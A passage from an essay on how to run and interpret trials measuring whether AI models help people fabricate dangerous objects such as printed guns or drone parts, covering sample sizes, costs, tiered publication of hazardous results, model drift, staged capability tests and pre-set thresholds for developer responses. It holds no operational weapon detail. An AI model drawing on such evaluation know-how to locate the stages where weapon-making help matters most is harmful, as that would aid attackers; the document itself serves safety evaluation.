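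Romero-Severson and colleagues respond differently to the same difficulty. They argue that people and outcomes vary too much for formal significance tests to be meaningful in uplift studies, and prefer detailed observations of how AI changes what people do. Their own work partly supports this. While developing the trial, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which used video and voice, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, a problem that a success rate would not have revealed. Observation is often enough for designing a safeguard, since it shows where the help occurs. But a government or company that has to decide whether the danger has crossed a threshold needs a number, and ten participants are too few to provide one. Even if ChatGPT had made no difference at Los Alamos, randomly splitting the same ten people would have given the ChatGPT group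 at least three of the four first-attempt successes about a quarter of the time.

Cost is a reasonable objection to a large trial. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 400 participants would cost almost $5 million if costs rose in proportion. A fabrication trial would probably cost less, because most of Active Site's costs were fixed and desktop printers are cheaper to run than a biological laboratory. METR considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, and suggests that companies pool their funding or that government AI institutes run the trials.

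A cheaper trial could start with two groups of people who all have a machine, and give AI help to only one group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would take only about 60 people in each group. The trial would show what AI adds for the many people who already own a printer, which is the more urgent question, though it wouldn't measure the interaction between AI and fabrication. If AI made no difference in this trial, there would be less reason to pay for the two groups without machines.

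### Sensitive results and old results

A trial can itself create an information hazard, meaning that its results could help someone cause harm. A paper that identified the stage where most people fail, and the advice that got them past it, would help a weapon-maker even if the trial involved only latches. Participants also gain skills, which is another reason to choose ordinary objects.

Secrecy also limits what readers can learn from these studies. Three of the 16 studies in Paskov's interviews are unlikely ever to be made public, and one interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, which readers need to know to judge a result.

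Publishing in tiers could solve much of this problem. The public version would include the number and skills of the participants, the models, the time limit, the scoring rules and each group's success rate. Only vetted researchers and officials would see the chat records, the reasons for specific failures and which dangerous item the proxy represents. An advisory board could decide what belongs in each version, as a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security did before Active Site published its trial. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board, so a more independent one might be better for future trials.

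Results also go out of date quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated most of the robot-dog tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that had taken the Claude team 181 minutes ten months earlier. A researcher only had to connect the laptop, enter the first prompt and approve the model's actions. The 2025 trial had measured how much AI helped people with four tasks that, by 2026, hardly needed people. The model still couldn't control the ball well enough to fetch it.

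A model can change during a trial. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. Evaluators therefore need the developer to keep one version available until the trial ends.

Some results go out of date faster than others. A finding that AI adds nothing stops being reliable when better models appear, while a finding that AI helps a lot is more likely to hold unless safeguards improve. The measured success rate of people without AI also stays valid for longer. METR considers this baseline one of the main benefits of the Active Site trial, because experts had disagreed widely about how capable novices were. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between.

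Those quicker tests could follow the stages of the larger trial. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a trial in which the job was to fly a drone through an office to find and follow a person. Andon Labs, a partner company, divided the job into five necessary tasks and tested 15 models on simulations of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference level on four tasks in at least one run, but on only three on average. It mapped the office poorly, and when it flew the real drone, it steered into a wall it had identified as a doorway.

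Someone who tested only the whole mission would have recorded a failure, and might have been surprised when a later model succeeded. The separate scores show that only one weak stage prevented success. Fabrication tests could track progress in the same way, by checking every few months whether new models can correct a flawed design, plan how to make a part or diagnose a failed part from a photograph. Occasional trials with people would then show how well those scores predict success in making finished objects.

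### Which result should trigger which response

Evaluators should decide what action each possible result would lead to before they see the results. Otherwise a developer that dislikes the result can argue that the effect was too small to matter, and a campaigner can treat any difference as proof of danger. The large developers' safety frameworks have no threshold for conventional weapons, so evaluators would have to set one.

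Amazon's study separates a preliminary signal from a confirmed finding, and a fabrication trial could do the same. For example, evaluators might decide that a gain in finished objects matters only if it is at least 5 percentage points. If a first trial found a gain above that, they would run a second, larger trial. If the whole 95% confidence interval from the combined data lay above 5 points, the developer would have to act. If it all lay below, the developer could treat the model as adding little until a better model appeared. If the interval included 5 points, the result would count as undecided.

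Under this rule, the Active Site result would have counted as undecided, although many readers took it as reassuring. There were so few successes that the data are compatible with a gain of about 6 or 7 points.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a finished object can do. For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore expected the danger to rise less than the success rate. Setting a threshold for printed guns or drone parts would first require similar estimates.

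The pattern across the four groups should determine who acts:

| Result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds little, with or without a machine | People can already get equivalent help, or can't use what AI offers | No new restrictions; test again when models improve |
| AI takes people further but they finish no more objects | A later stage is blocking them | Developers prepare safeguards; evaluators retest that stage first |
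| AI helps even without a machine | The help doesn't depend on fabrication | Developers strengthen refusals and monitoring for that kind of request |
| AI helps mainly people who have a machine | The two resources work on different stages, or AI helps correct failed parts | Developers act as above; manufacturing services check relevant orders more closely |
| The machine helps a lot and AI adds little | Equipment was the main barrier | Governments concentrate on regulated parts, files and machines; limits on AI would achieve little |

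Chat records from the trial could make these responses more precise. If nearly all the uplift came from one kind of advice, a developer could restrict that advice for suspicious requests and still help people with harmless projects such as mending cupboards. The evaluators should then repeat the trial with the safeguard in place to check whether it removes the uplift and count how many harmless requests it blocks.

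Developers should start building safeguards before a trial gives a worrying result, because safeguards can take months to build. METR recommends having tested safeguards ready to switch on. The developer of a hosted model can do this, and can restrict the model after release if a later trial finds a problem. An open-weight model can't be restricted this way once it is released, so the trial would have to come first. If there isn't time for a trial, the developer should assume that the model will help at least as much as the most helpful model already tested among those with similar abilities.
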